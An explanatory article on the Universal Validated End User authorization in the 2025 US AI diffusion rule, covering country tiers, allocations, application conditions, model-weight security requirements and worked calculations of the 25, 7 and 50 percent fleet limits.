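# Universal Verified End User status for AI data centers under the 2025 AI diffusion rule

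## The 2025 rule and the place of the authorization in it

Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status was an authorization in US export law for companies that build AI data centers abroad. It would have let an approved company install advanced AI chips in most countries without seeking a license for each purchase. Only companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories could apply, and a holder had to keep most of its AI computing power inside that group. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers US export controls, created the status in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It was part of a much larger regulation, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", commonly called the AI diffusion rule. The official word is "Validated", but press accounts such as TechRepublic's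 *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* sometimes use "Verified" for the same status.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS published it in the Federal Register two days later as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and public comments were due the same day. Data center operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the most demanding security requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so it never held any company to the limits. A new regulation formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026.

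### Export licenses and AI chips

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods don't need one. For items on BIS's control list, the need for a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President the power to control exports, which the President exercises mainly through the Commerce Department, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The act also covers reexports, in which an item moves from one foreign country to another, and transfers between two parties inside one foreign country.

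US jurisdiction also covers some goods made abroad. Factories in Taiwan make most of the AI chips that Nvidia and its American competitors design. The foreign direct product rule puts these chips under US control because they are made with US technology, software or manufacturing equipment. A shipment directly from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia can therefore need a US license.

BIS began to require licenses for advanced AI chips in October 2022, at first for China. It said it was worried that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips for weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance, and that even small numbers would help them. A year later it extended the requirement to the countries in three of its standing lists, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Many of these countries are not adversaries of the United States, such as Armenia, Azerbaijan and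 Bahrain, which are all listed in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

The AI diffusion rule extended the license requirement worldwide. BIS had already addressed small quantities of chips reaching dangerous users, and it now turned to large quantities anywhere. Training the most advanced AI models takes very large clusters of chips, and the agency wanted those clusters located where there was little risk of theft, misuse or diversion (the onward movement of chips to a forbidden user). It pointed to credible public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was necessary. The rule put no new restriction on customers who use a model over the internet, so a business in Brazil could still have used an American model running in Virginia.

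### Total processing performance

A rule that rations quantities needs a unit, and a simple count of chips would serve badly, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). To find it, take the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

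Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models when BIS was drafting the rule, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, and the product comes out the same, which is the reason for including bit length at all: a chip does not look more powerful merely because someone rated it on shorter numbers. Where the products differ, the highest one counts. (Nvidia also advertises an 8-bit speed twice as high, which depends on skipping zeros in the data. TPP ignores it.)

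The worldwide license requirement applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their TPP per square millimeter of silicon was high enough. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

Amounts of TPP are easier to picture in H100 equivalents, calculated by dividing by the TPP of one H100, about 15,800. The rule's limits convert to round numbers of H100s. An exemption for small orders stops at 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, and a ceiling elsewhere in the text of 633 million TPP is almost exactly 40,000 H100s. BIS probably started from chip counts and converted them to TPP. Setting the limits in TPP still matters, because a later chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would have used up a quota twice as fast.

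### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups. It did not name the groups, but commentators, including Perkins Coie in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), soon called them Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had acted to prevent diversion and whose companies could be expected to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its partners. A company in Tier 1 could generally receive chips without a license once it had certified that it would not pass them on or rent them out in certain ways. Its headquarters and those of any ultimate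 parent also had to be in Tier 1, so the French subsidiary of an Indian company would not have qualified.

Tier 3 was Macau plus the 22 countries in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule kept the existing policy for Tier 3, under which BIS presumes that it will refuse a license.

All other countries were in Tier 2, a very mixed group. It included India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, where large cloud companies run data centers or want to. It also included Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, including Poland. AI chip exports to the Gulf states had required licenses since 2023, but the requirement was new for Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland.

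### The country allocation and the problem it created

For each Tier 2 country, BIS set a country allocation, a cap on the chips it would license to that country from 2025 to 2027. The cap was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100 equivalents, for India and Malta alike. According to the regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the cap applied to the total over the three years, and chips shipped before 2025 did not count toward it. BIS would presume approval for exports up to the cap and had a policy of denying those beyond it. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent, to about 100,000 H100 equivalents, but no country was listed as having done so when the rule came out.

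An American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia could not use the license-free route for Tier 1, because its headquarters were in Tier 1 but the data center was not. The exemption for small orders would hardly have helped, because its limit of about 1,700 H100s a year applied to the ultimate parent company, however many sites it opened. That left an ordinary license, with a purchase order attached to each application. BIS's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), confirmed that any chips the agency licensed to a company without validated status would count against the host country's allocation.

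If the company had bought 30,000 H100s for the Malaysian site, they would have used about 475 million TPP, or 60 percent of the national cap. That would have left about 20,000 H100 equivalents until the end of 2027 for all other licensed buyers in Malaysia, including rival American cloud companies and Malaysian firms.

The rule is less clear than most summaries suggest about what would have happened to an American applicant once the cap was full. One paragraph of the licensing policy in AGORA's copy grants a presumption of approval to applicants headquartered in Tier 1, apparently wherever the chips are going. The next applies the allocation to exports into any Tier 2 country. Both paragraphs cover an American data center in Malaysia, and neither establishes which one prevails. BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*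 (2025), describes denial after the cap as the general policy and makes no exception for American owners. A company planning to spend billions of dollars on a site would not have wanted to rely on the presumption of approval.

BIS had concluded that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad for the United States to stay ahead in AI, and that they might also need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. The rule therefore needed a way to let trusted companies operate outside the national caps, and BIS had an older program it could adapt.

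### From validated end users to the universal authorization

BIS introduced the older program, the "validated end-user" authorization, for China in June 2007 through *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007). Under this program, the government vets the recipient once instead of reviewing each shipment. After it approves a user and a list of items, any exporter may fill that user's orders for those items without an individual license. BIS later extended the program to India. It continued to cover particular factories and firms, and its best-known beneficiaries were the Chinese plants of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix.

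BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) announced the program's extension to AI data centers on 30 September, and the change took effect on 2 October. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* describes a more demanding procedure than the original one. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments would decide on each application together. They could ask for a list of the data center's current and potential customers, its physical and computer security plans, and details of its dealings with companies on US blacklists. They would also look for assurances from the host government that the technology would be safe there. An approved operator had to report on its chips and customers twice a year and might have to admit American inspectors.

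Approval under the 2024 program applied to specific data centers and was useful only where AI chips needed a license. A data center in Saudi Arabia could benefit, but one in Malaysia had no reason to apply because American chips could go there freely. That changed within months, when the January 2025 rule required licenses worldwide. Validated status then offered a way to avoid both the licensing paperwork and the national cap in every Tier 2 country.

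The AI diffusion rule split the data center program in two. One part, National Validated End User (NVEU) status, was open to companies headquartered anywhere outside Tier 3, which needed a separate authorization for each country where they wanted to build. Each NVEU's computing power in a country was capped at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100 equivalents) in the first quarter of 2025, and the cap rose in steps to 5.064 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. BIS set these caps to lag about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to require. The country allocation for unvalidated buyers was so tight that by 2027 a single NVEU could have held more than six times as much computing power in Malaysia as BIS was prepared to license to all unvalidated buyers there combined over three years.

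UVEU status, the universal form, was for companies headquartered in Tier 1 countries. One authorization covered every country outside Tier 3, and chips sent to a holder did not count against any country's allocation. The obvious candidates were the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that own and run cloud data centers on the largest scale. They already operate in dozens of countries.

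The rule set each holder's limits as shares of its own fleet, with no fixed ceiling in TPP. The fleet was all the controlled AI chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, measured in TPP. A holder could place at most 25 percent of its fleet outside Tier 1, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside Tier 1. A holder headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its fleet there. A company could therefore have installed more computing power in Malaysia or the Emirates as it built more at home.

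## Who could obtain the status, and on what conditions

Section 748.15 of the export regulations covered eligibility and applications for UVEU status, and Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 listed the conditions in 19 numbered paragraphs. Most of the conditions also applied to NVEUs.

### The application

BIS required the applicant to be the company that owned the chips, because different companies often own a data center's building, guard it, own its servers and manage their software security. If the chips' owner could not itself certify that the data center met every condition, it had to name the other companies and supply signed certifications from them. Microsoft, for example, could have rented a hall from a Malaysian landlord, installed its own chips there and attached the landlord's signed certification about guards and fences to its application.

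Section 748.15, in AGORA's copy, required any separate company that operated the chips to hold UVEU status itself. Only Tier 1 companies could hold the status, so an American cloud company could not have used UVEU for a site where a Malaysian or Emirati partner ran its servers. The section does not define "operator". A landlord who supplies only power and cooling probably isn't one, but one whose technicians also maintain the servers might be.

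An applicant had to be headquartered in Tier 1 or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. Under a literal reading, the French subsidiary of an Indian company would have met this requirement, even though it could not have used the license-free route for sites inside Tier 1. BIS may not have intended this. The subsidiary might have gained little anyway, because the three percentage limits included chips owned by its parent, and many of those might have been in India.

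The application required little paperwork by the standards of export control. The applicant listed the types of chip it wanted and described any business it did with Tier 3 governments or armed forces, its export compliance program, and its plan for keeping certain Chinese equipment out of its data centers. The 2024 program had required a customer list, which is awkward for a large cloud company to supply, but BIS now required one only from NVEU applicants.

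BIS was to decide on a complete UVEU application within 30 days of receiving it, and it could not add requirements to those in Supplement No. 10. Neither commitment was absolute. The 30-day limit applied only "as appropriate", and since the application had to be complete, a request for more documents could have delayed the start. A company that was refused would still have been eligible for ordinary licenses. An approved company would have been added to a public list, Supplement No. 7 to Part 748, and could have shown suppliers its approval letter in the meantime.

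### Notice of new sites and new countries

A holder could build in another country without further approval, but it had to notify BIS. Section 748.15 required notice of any data center in a new location, including its physical address, 180 days before the first chips went there. Paragraph 5 of Supplement No. 10 required a second notice 60 days before moving chips from one country to another under the authorization, or before building or fitting out a data center in a country the company had not previously mentioned to BIS.

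Neither the 180-day nor the 60-day period would have mattered much to a company building from the ground up, because a large data center usually takes well over six months to build and the company could have given notice during construction. The 180-day period would have hurt a company that leased a finished data hall, which might have stood empty for half a year, and the 60-day period would have slowed one that wanted to shift chips quickly between regions as demand changed.

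Paragraph 5 also let BIS respond to a notice by requiring a license to move the chips or by setting additional conditions for entry into the country. The paragraph gives no criteria or deadline for either. BIS could therefore have approved a company in 30 days as a generally trustworthy operator, then set terms for Saudi Arabia, for example, when the company gave notice of a site there. A holder could not have relied on "universal" status as confidently in the Gulf as in Poland.

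The authorization covered chips for the holder's own use. A company could not have brought 10,000 H100s into Malaysia as a UVEU and sold half of them to a local firm, unless that firm had separate authorization to receive them.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference abroad

Supplement No. 10 restricted what a foreign site could do with its chips, and the main restriction was on training. The rule created a new control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10²⁶ computational operations. This threshold could rise, because a note in the rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable model with public weights. A strong new open model would therefore have exempted some closed ones.

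A UVEU could not train a controlled model, "in whole or in part", outside Tier 1 without permission from BIS. The words "in part" would have stopped a company from splitting one training run between Virginia and Malaysia. A UVEU also could not rent its chips to a company headquartered outside Tier 1 for training such a model, even if the chips were in Virginia.

A site did not have to be enormous for this to matter. Suppose a Malaysian data center had 30,000 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, a realistic rate for training:

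30,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At that rate the site would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 14 weeks. A hyperscaler could have built it and used it for almost anything except training the largest AI models.

The rule allowed fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, to use up to 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁶ floor, that is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or a little over three weeks for the same 30,000 chips. This would have been ample for adapting a model to Malay or to insurance claims. Long reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on problems, might have exceeded the limit. The condition is unclear on whether several rounds of fine-tuning on one model would have counted together.

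Running finished models, known as inference, was unrestricted. Customers could use a model over the internet or rent chips to run their own, and under the supplement this would change only if BIS put equivalent limits on data centers in the United States. Holders still had to keep their chips from the military and intelligence services of Tier 3 countries, and from any others that BIS warned them about. They also had to prevent uses that enabled human rights abuses, including censorship and unlawful surveillance. That is a broad duty for a company renting out servers by the hour, and the supplement gives little guidance on how closely a holder had to look into its customers' work.

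### Where the weights could be

UVEUs could store the weights of controlled models anywhere in Tier 1. In Tier 2 countries such as Malaysia, a Tier 1 company had to own or operate the data center, which also had to meet the main security standards by 15 January 2026. A data center that a Malaysian company both owned and operated could not have held the weights, even with NVEU status. Running a model in Malaysia requires a copy of its weights there, so an American developer that wanted to serve a controlled model from inside the country would have needed a site owned or run by a Tier 1 company. The hyperscalers were the most likely to have one.

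The weights had to be on dedicated machines that held no other organization's data. The holder also had to limit how fast information could leave through each connection to the model. If someone could extract the complete weights through a connection in six months or less, the holder could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one that takes questions and returns answers. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, the six-month limit is equivalent to about 63 kilobytes per second. Sending chatbot replies to a few hundred people at once would exceed that rate, so nearly every commercial service would have needed the narrow interface, which most already had.

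None of this applied to open models, because Supplement No. 10 exempts the intentional publication of weights, data or code. Morrison Foerster lists the control on closed weights among the provisions that BIS removed in November 2026.

### Security, ownership and Chinese equipment

Supplement No. 10 from the Bureau of Industry and Security covers security in much more detail than anything else. Data centers had to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security program for commercial cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The core server areas could have no windows, and each site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response. The holder had to vet staff who entered unescorted, generally excluding anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 government or military,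 and run a program against insider threats. It also had to track shipments and report thefts within 30 days. No one in a Tier 3 country could be in a position to control or influence the holder, which had to report its Tier 3 shareholders and lenders, apart from very small stakes in most listed companies. The holder, its parents and its subsidiaries could not have research agreements or joint activities with military or military-intelligence users as the export regulations define them. They also had to follow US limits on investment in sensitive Chinese technology, even if they were not American. The holder had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Tier 3 companies, or on equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission lists as security risks, such as Huawei's.

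The American hyperscalers already sold cloud services to US government agencies at the FedRAMP High level, but mostly from data centers in the United States, so they would have had to bring their foreign sites up to the same level. The equipment condition could have been harder for some European and Asian applicants to meet, since telecommunications companies in several Tier 1 countries had bought from Huawei for years.

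BIS could punish a breach by revoking the status in one country or worldwide, by refusing future licenses, or by imposing the ordinary penalties of export law. It could also end a UVEU's ability to operate in a country, even if the company had done nothing wrong, if the United States had an arrangement with the host government and either side withdrew from it. The supplement does not explain what would have happened to chips already installed, which would have mattered to a company considering a data center with a working life of 15 or 20 years.

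### Four ways to get chips to a Tier 2 site

An American company building in a Tier 2 country had three alternatives to UVEU status: NVEU status, an individual license, and the exemption for small orders.

| Route | Approval | Limit on quantity | Counted against the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UVEU | One application, then notice of each new site | Percentages of the company's fleet | No |
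| NVEU | One application per country | Fixed ceiling per company and country | No |
| Individual license | An application with a purchase order | Generally the quantity on the order | Yes |
| Exemption for small orders | None, but certification and reports to BIS | About 1,700 H100 equivalents a year | No |

Individual licenses would have been cumbersome for a large project. BIS would generally have limited each one to the quantity on the purchase order, and the company would have had one year to ship instead of the usual four. A company ordering in stages for several countries would have had to keep applying for new licenses.

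The exemption was for laboratories, universities and small firms. A Tier 1 owner could count chips against the yearly limit of another company that would operate them. An exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. A company running 1,700 H100s at the rate assumed above would have needed more than four and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so BIS had little reason to worry about frontier training on that many chips.

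NVEU status is the interesting comparison. BIS seems to have designed it mainly for companies from Tier 2, but BIS's question-and-answer page confirms that Tier 1 companies could apply too, "with certain limitations" that it does not explain. The ceilings rose every quarter until 2027:

| Period | Ceiling per company and country (million TPP) | H100 equivalents, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
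| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each figure is the total a company could have had installed in the country at that time, including chips from earlier quarters. Chips that had failed, or that the company had lost, sold or moved elsewhere, did not count.

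The three percentage limits applied only to companies with UVEU status. On the text alone, an American company could have avoided them by applying instead for NVEU status in each country where it wanted data centers. For many companies this would have allowed larger foreign sites. For example, a company with a million H100 equivalents could have put 70,000 of them (7 percent) in any one Tier 2 country as a UVEU, but 120,000 in early 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 as an NVEU. The 7 percent limit would have exceeded the 2027 NVEU ceiling only for a company with more than about 4.6 million H100 equivalents (320,000 ÷ 0.07).

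NVEU approval, however, would have been slower and less certain. The process had no 30-day target, and BIS could impose extra requirements depending on the location and might first seek assurances from the host government. BIS would also have asked for customer lists and a way to prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between them and nearby secure servers. BIS could presumably have refused an American applicant that was plainly trying to avoid the percentages, though nothing in section 748.15 requires it to.

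NVEU status would also have let a local partner operate the chips if the partner had its own NVEU authorization. The UVEU rules did not allow this for a partner from Tier 2. A company planning one or two very large sites with local partners might well have preferred NVEU status. UVEU status was a better fit for a company that wanted modest data centers in 30 countries without making 30 applications.

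### Licenses after a country's allocation was full

How much an American company needed validated status depends partly on what BIS would have done with its license applications once a country's allocation was used up. Under section 742.6, the presumption of approval covers exports either to a Tier 1 country or to a company headquartered in one, and the country allocation covers exports either to a Tier 2 country or to a company headquartered in one. The two provisions conflict for an American company in Malaysia or an Indian company in France, because both apply.

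The overlap disappears only if one "or" means "and". Reading the "or" in the presumption of approval that way would have applied the cap to American companies in Malaysia, whereas reading the "or" in the allocation that way would have exempted them. Lawyers often argue for the reading that leaves no words redundant, but that argument favors neither reading here, because each makes a few words in one of the policies redundant.

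BIS states on its question-and-answer page that licensed chips count against the host country's allocation. Its example is a "company ABC" of no stated nationality, and the regulation totals all the chips licensed to each destination with no exception for American buyers, so an American company's licensed chips would have counted.

BIS could, however, have counted American purchases toward Malaysia's 50,000 H100 equivalents and kept approving American applications after the total was reached, while refusing Malaysian ones. This is probably the best reading of the example and the presumption of approval together, because it fits the example and gives the presumption an effect. It would also have been hard to explain to Malaysia, because American buyers could have used up a quota that did not bind them. The general policy of denial in BIS's press release is evidence against this reading. Under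 either reading, BIS could still have refused an American company, because a presumption of approval does not guarantee it. A company with UVEU status would not have faced this question.

### Whether any company applied

Companies could apply for the status before they had to comply with the rest of the rule. BIS said it made the authorizations effective on publication so that companies able to move quickly could use them. This gave companies about four months to apply, from mid-January 2025 until BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

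Companies had little reason to hurry to apply. Until 15 May, exporters could still ship AI chips to Malaysia or Poland without a license, and a new administration had taken office a week after the rule came out. BIS's page on the rule lists no applicants or holders. There may still have been some, since a company could have applied privately or held an approval letter before BIS added its name to the public list.

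If any company obtained the status, it could not have completed the notice period for a new data center while BIS still intended to enforce the rule. A company that gave notice on 13 January 2025, the day the rule took effect, would have had to wait until 12 July to send the first chips to the site under the authorization, two months after BIS abandoned enforcement.

### From application to first shipment

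Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and an American cloud company with a fleet of 500,000 H100 equivalents wanted to open its first data center in Malaysia. The company would lease a finished hall from a local landlord, own and run the servers itself, and install 30,000 H100s. Those chips would make up 6 percent of its fleet, just under the 7 percent limit, and it would have no other chips outside Tier 1.

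The company submits a complete application on 1 September 2025. It certifies the conditions it controls and attaches the landlord's certification for the guards and the building. BIS approves the application by 1 October, and on the same day the company gives both notices, one for its entry into Malaysia and one for the address of the hall. It can begin fitting out the hall 60 days after the notices, on 30 November. The first chips can arrive 180 days after the notices, on 30 March 2026, about seven months after the application. The main security standards apply from 15 January 2026, so the hall has to meet them before any chips arrive.

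BIS might also respond to the notice by setting conditions for Malaysia, such as extra inspections. American officials have worried that Malaysia is a route for smuggling chips to China. The supplement sets no deadline for BIS to tell the company whether it will impose conditions.

Of the other routes, only NVEU status would have suited this project. It would have allowed 120,000 H100 equivalents in Malaysia by early 2026, four times what the company wanted, but the company would have had to hand over a customer list, and there was no target date for a decision. Under the exemption for small orders, the company would have needed almost 18 years to bring in 30,000 H100s. An individual license would have used 60 percent of Malaysia's allocation.

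Once the company had UVEU status, its second foreign project, a hall in Poland, would have required new notices but no new application. To later move 5,000 of its chips from Malaysia to Poland, the company would have had to tell BIS 60 days ahead, and BIS could still have required a license.

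## How the 25, 7 and 50 percent limits were calculated

All three percentages came from paragraph 6 of Supplement No. 10. Holders headquartered anywhere in Tier 1 could not "transfer or install" more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside Tier 1, or more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. Holders headquartered in the United States also could not transfer or install more than 50 percent of their total abroad. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade regulations, still carried the paragraph in August 2026, more than a year after BIS decided not to enforce it.

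Let F be the company's fleet, U the part of it in the United States, A the part in the 18 allied countries and territories, and T the part outside Tier 1. Let t be the part in any one country outside Tier 1. All of these are amounts of TPP, and F = U + A + T. The limits were:

T ≤ 0.25 × F

t ≤ 0.07 × F, for each country

A + T ≤ 0.50 × F, for US companies only

Summaries of the rule usually restate the first and third limits as minimums. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, says a company must keep 75 percent of its computing power in Tier 1 and 50 percent in the United States. The arithmetic is the same, but the difference between "cannot install" and "must keep" would have mattered to a company retiring chips at home.

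"Outside Tier 1" includes Tier 3 countries such as China. A holder could not send new chips to China under the authorization, but any advanced chips it already owned there would have counted toward its 25 percent limit.

### Which chips belonged to the fleet

The calculation in paragraph 6 covered chips at or above the control threshold, including those of the holder's parents and subsidiaries (see also Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025).

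Older chips would have counted too, because paragraph 6 has no starting date, whereas the country allocation left out chips shipped before 2025. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. Each one would have counted as about 0.32 of an H100. A company's old A100s in Virginia would have raised its limits abroad, and any in Singapore would have counted against those limits.

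Chips the company designed itself also counted. Google's Trillium, an AI chip introduced in 2024, performs 918 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 14,700, or 93 percent of an H100's. A Trillium chip in Iowa would have added almost as much to Google's total computing power as an H100 bought from Nvidia.

Chips below the threshold did not count in the fleet or against the limits. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, did not count against the country allocation. Paragraph 6 used the same threshold, so a holder could have filled a data hall in Malaysia with H20s without using any of its 7 percent limit. The H20 is poor for training but reasonably good for inference, which would have been most of a foreign site's work.

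Because the limits were measured in TPP, a company could have kept a large share of its chips abroad if they were its older ones. Harithas, using conversions from the research firm SemiAnalysis, equates 50,000 H100s with 13,192 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, so one GB300 counts as about 3.8 H100s. A company with 100,000 GB300s in the United States and 28,000 H100s in Malaysia would have had 22 percent of its chips in Malaysia but only 6.9 percent of its TPP, just under the 7 percent limit.

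### Rented chips, stored chips and corporate groups

A rented chip counted toward its owner's total. Microsoft, for example, rents AI servers from CoreWeave, a company that buys chips and rents them out. CoreWeave's chips in Texas would have raised CoreWeave's limits abroad but not Microsoft's. If a company bought 200,000 H100s for a site in Texas instead of renting them, its limit for all of Tier 2 would have risen by 50,000 and its limit in each country by 14,000.

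Renting could also have helped a company that had reached its limit in Malaysia, because chips it rented there from another holder would not have counted against its own 7 percent. But the owner of those chips would have needed a large fleet elsewhere. A leasing company whose only chips were 20,000 H100s in Malaysia would have had 100 percent of its fleet in one Tier 2 country, and would have needed about 266,000 more H100s outside Malaysia to get down to 7 percent.

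The paragraph does not define ownership. Cloud companies finance some of their equipment through long leases, under which a bank or a specially created company may keep legal title while the cloud company bears most of the cost and risk. A strict reading would have excluded chips leased this way from the cloud company's fleet, whether they were in Ohio or Malaysia.

The definition of the corporate group is also loose. It gives no minimum shareholding for a subsidiary, so it is unclear whether a half-owned joint venture's chips would have counted in full, in part or not at all. It covers a holder's parents and subsidiaries but doesn't mention its sister companies. If a parent owned a million H100s in the United States and two of its subsidiaries held UVEU status, each subsidiary could have counted the parent's million as its own. Each might then have put about 75,000 in Malaysia, together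 twice what the parent could have put there by applying in its own name. BIS would surely have objected, and it could have read "parent entities" to include everything the parent controlled.

Chips did not have to be in use to count in these calculations. The limits applied to chips a company transferred as well as those it installed, so 5,000 H100s stored in a Malaysian warehouse would have used up part of the 7 percent. In the United States, the test was ownership, so a company could have counted chips stored in Nevada toward its total. Chips on order would not have counted until the company owned them.

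The legal route by which a chip reached a country did not matter either. Once a company held UVEU status, chips it had brought to Malaysia under an ordinary license or the exemption for small orders still counted toward its share there. The same would presumably have applied if it had also obtained NVEU status for Malaysia, since paragraph 6 makes no exception for chips covered by another authorization.

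### A fleet of one million H100 equivalents

An American company with a fleet of exactly one million H100 equivalents, or about 15.8 billion TPP, would have had these limits:

| Limit | Share of fleet | H100 equivalents | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the United States | 50% | 500,000 | 7.9 billion |
| Maximum outside Tier 1 | 25% | 250,000 | 4.0 billion |
| Maximum in one country outside Tier 1 | 7% | 70,000 | 1.1 billion |

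The company would have needed at least four countries to use its whole Tier 2 allowance, for example 70,000 each in Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates and 40,000 in Brazil. Three countries at 70,000 each would have held only 210,000. The four-country minimum applies to a fleet of any size, since three countries at 7 percent make 21 percent. A company that wanted all its Tier 2 capacity in one or two very large sites would have been limited to 7 or 14 percent.

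Chips in Tier 2 also used up part of the 50 percent that an American company could keep abroad. If the company had 250,000 H100 equivalents in Tier 2, it could have had only another 250,000 in all 18 allies together. A company that had already built heavily in Ireland, Germany and Japan would have had less room in Tier 2 than the 25 percent limit suggests:

| Already in the 18 allies | Most the company could have placed in Tier 2 | Limit that stops it |
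|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 25 percent |
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 25 and 50 percent together |
| 350,000 | 150,000 | 50 percent |
| 450,000 | 50,000 | 50 percent |

The 50 percent limit would have affected the company's plans for Tier 2 only if the company put more than 250,000 chips in allied countries. Each chip beyond that in Germany, for example, would have meant one fewer that it could put in Malaysia or Brazil.

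A company headquartered in an allied country did not have to keep a minimum share of its computing power at home. A French company with the same fleet would have had to keep 750,000 H100 equivalents in Tier 1, but it could have put them all in Norway or the United States. It could have filled its Tier 2 allowance regardless of how it divided the rest among Tier 1 countries. An American company could not have put 600,000 in Norway, although BIS considered Norway safe enough to receive chips without a license. Only the 50 percent limit kept American companies' computing power in the United States even when the alternative was a close ally.

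The wording on headquarters left gaps in the limits. A company could qualify for the status through an ultimate parent in Tier 1, but paragraph 6 applied the 25 and 7 percent limits only to holders that were themselves headquartered there. Read literally, it would not have limited the Singapore subsidiary of an American company. Section 748.15, in AGORA's copy, subjects all UVEUs to paragraph 6, so BIS probably meant the limits to cover such a subsidiary too. The 50 percent limit had a similar gap, because an Irish subsidiary of an American company is not headquartered in the United States. BIS could have avoided both problems by requiring the American parent to apply.

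### The cost of growth at each limit

A company below its limits could have added chips in Tier 2 freely. Once it reached a limit, it could have expanded there only by also adding chips elsewhere.

Take a company with exactly 25 percent of its fleet in Tier 2. It adds one H100 there and n more in Tier 1, so its fleet grows by 1 + n and its Tier 2 allowance grows by a quarter of that. The allowance has to grow by at least one:

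0.25 × (1 + n) ≥ 1, so n ≥ 3

The same calculation works for the other two limits. For a limit of p, written as a fraction, each extra chip on the restricted side requires (1 − p) ÷ p chips on the other side:

| Limit reached | Extra chip goes to | Other chips needed | Where they could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | Any Tier 2 country | 3 | Tier 1 |
| 7 percent | The country at its limit | About 13.3 | Anywhere else, subject to the other limits |
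| 50 percent | Anywhere outside the United States | 1 | The United States |

A company at both the 25 and 50 percent limits would have had to place at least two of every four new chips in the United States and no more than one in Tier 2. The fourth could have gone to an ally.

The 7 percent limit required by far the most additional chips elsewhere for each chip added. Suppose the company with a million H100 equivalents had 70,000 in Malaysia and wanted 80,000. Its fleet would have had to reach 80,000 ÷ 0.07, or about 1,143,000, so it would have needed about 133,000 more chips elsewhere in addition to the 10,000 for Malaysia. Harithas puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, the 10,000 chips for Malaysia would have cost $250 million and the others about $3.3 billion.

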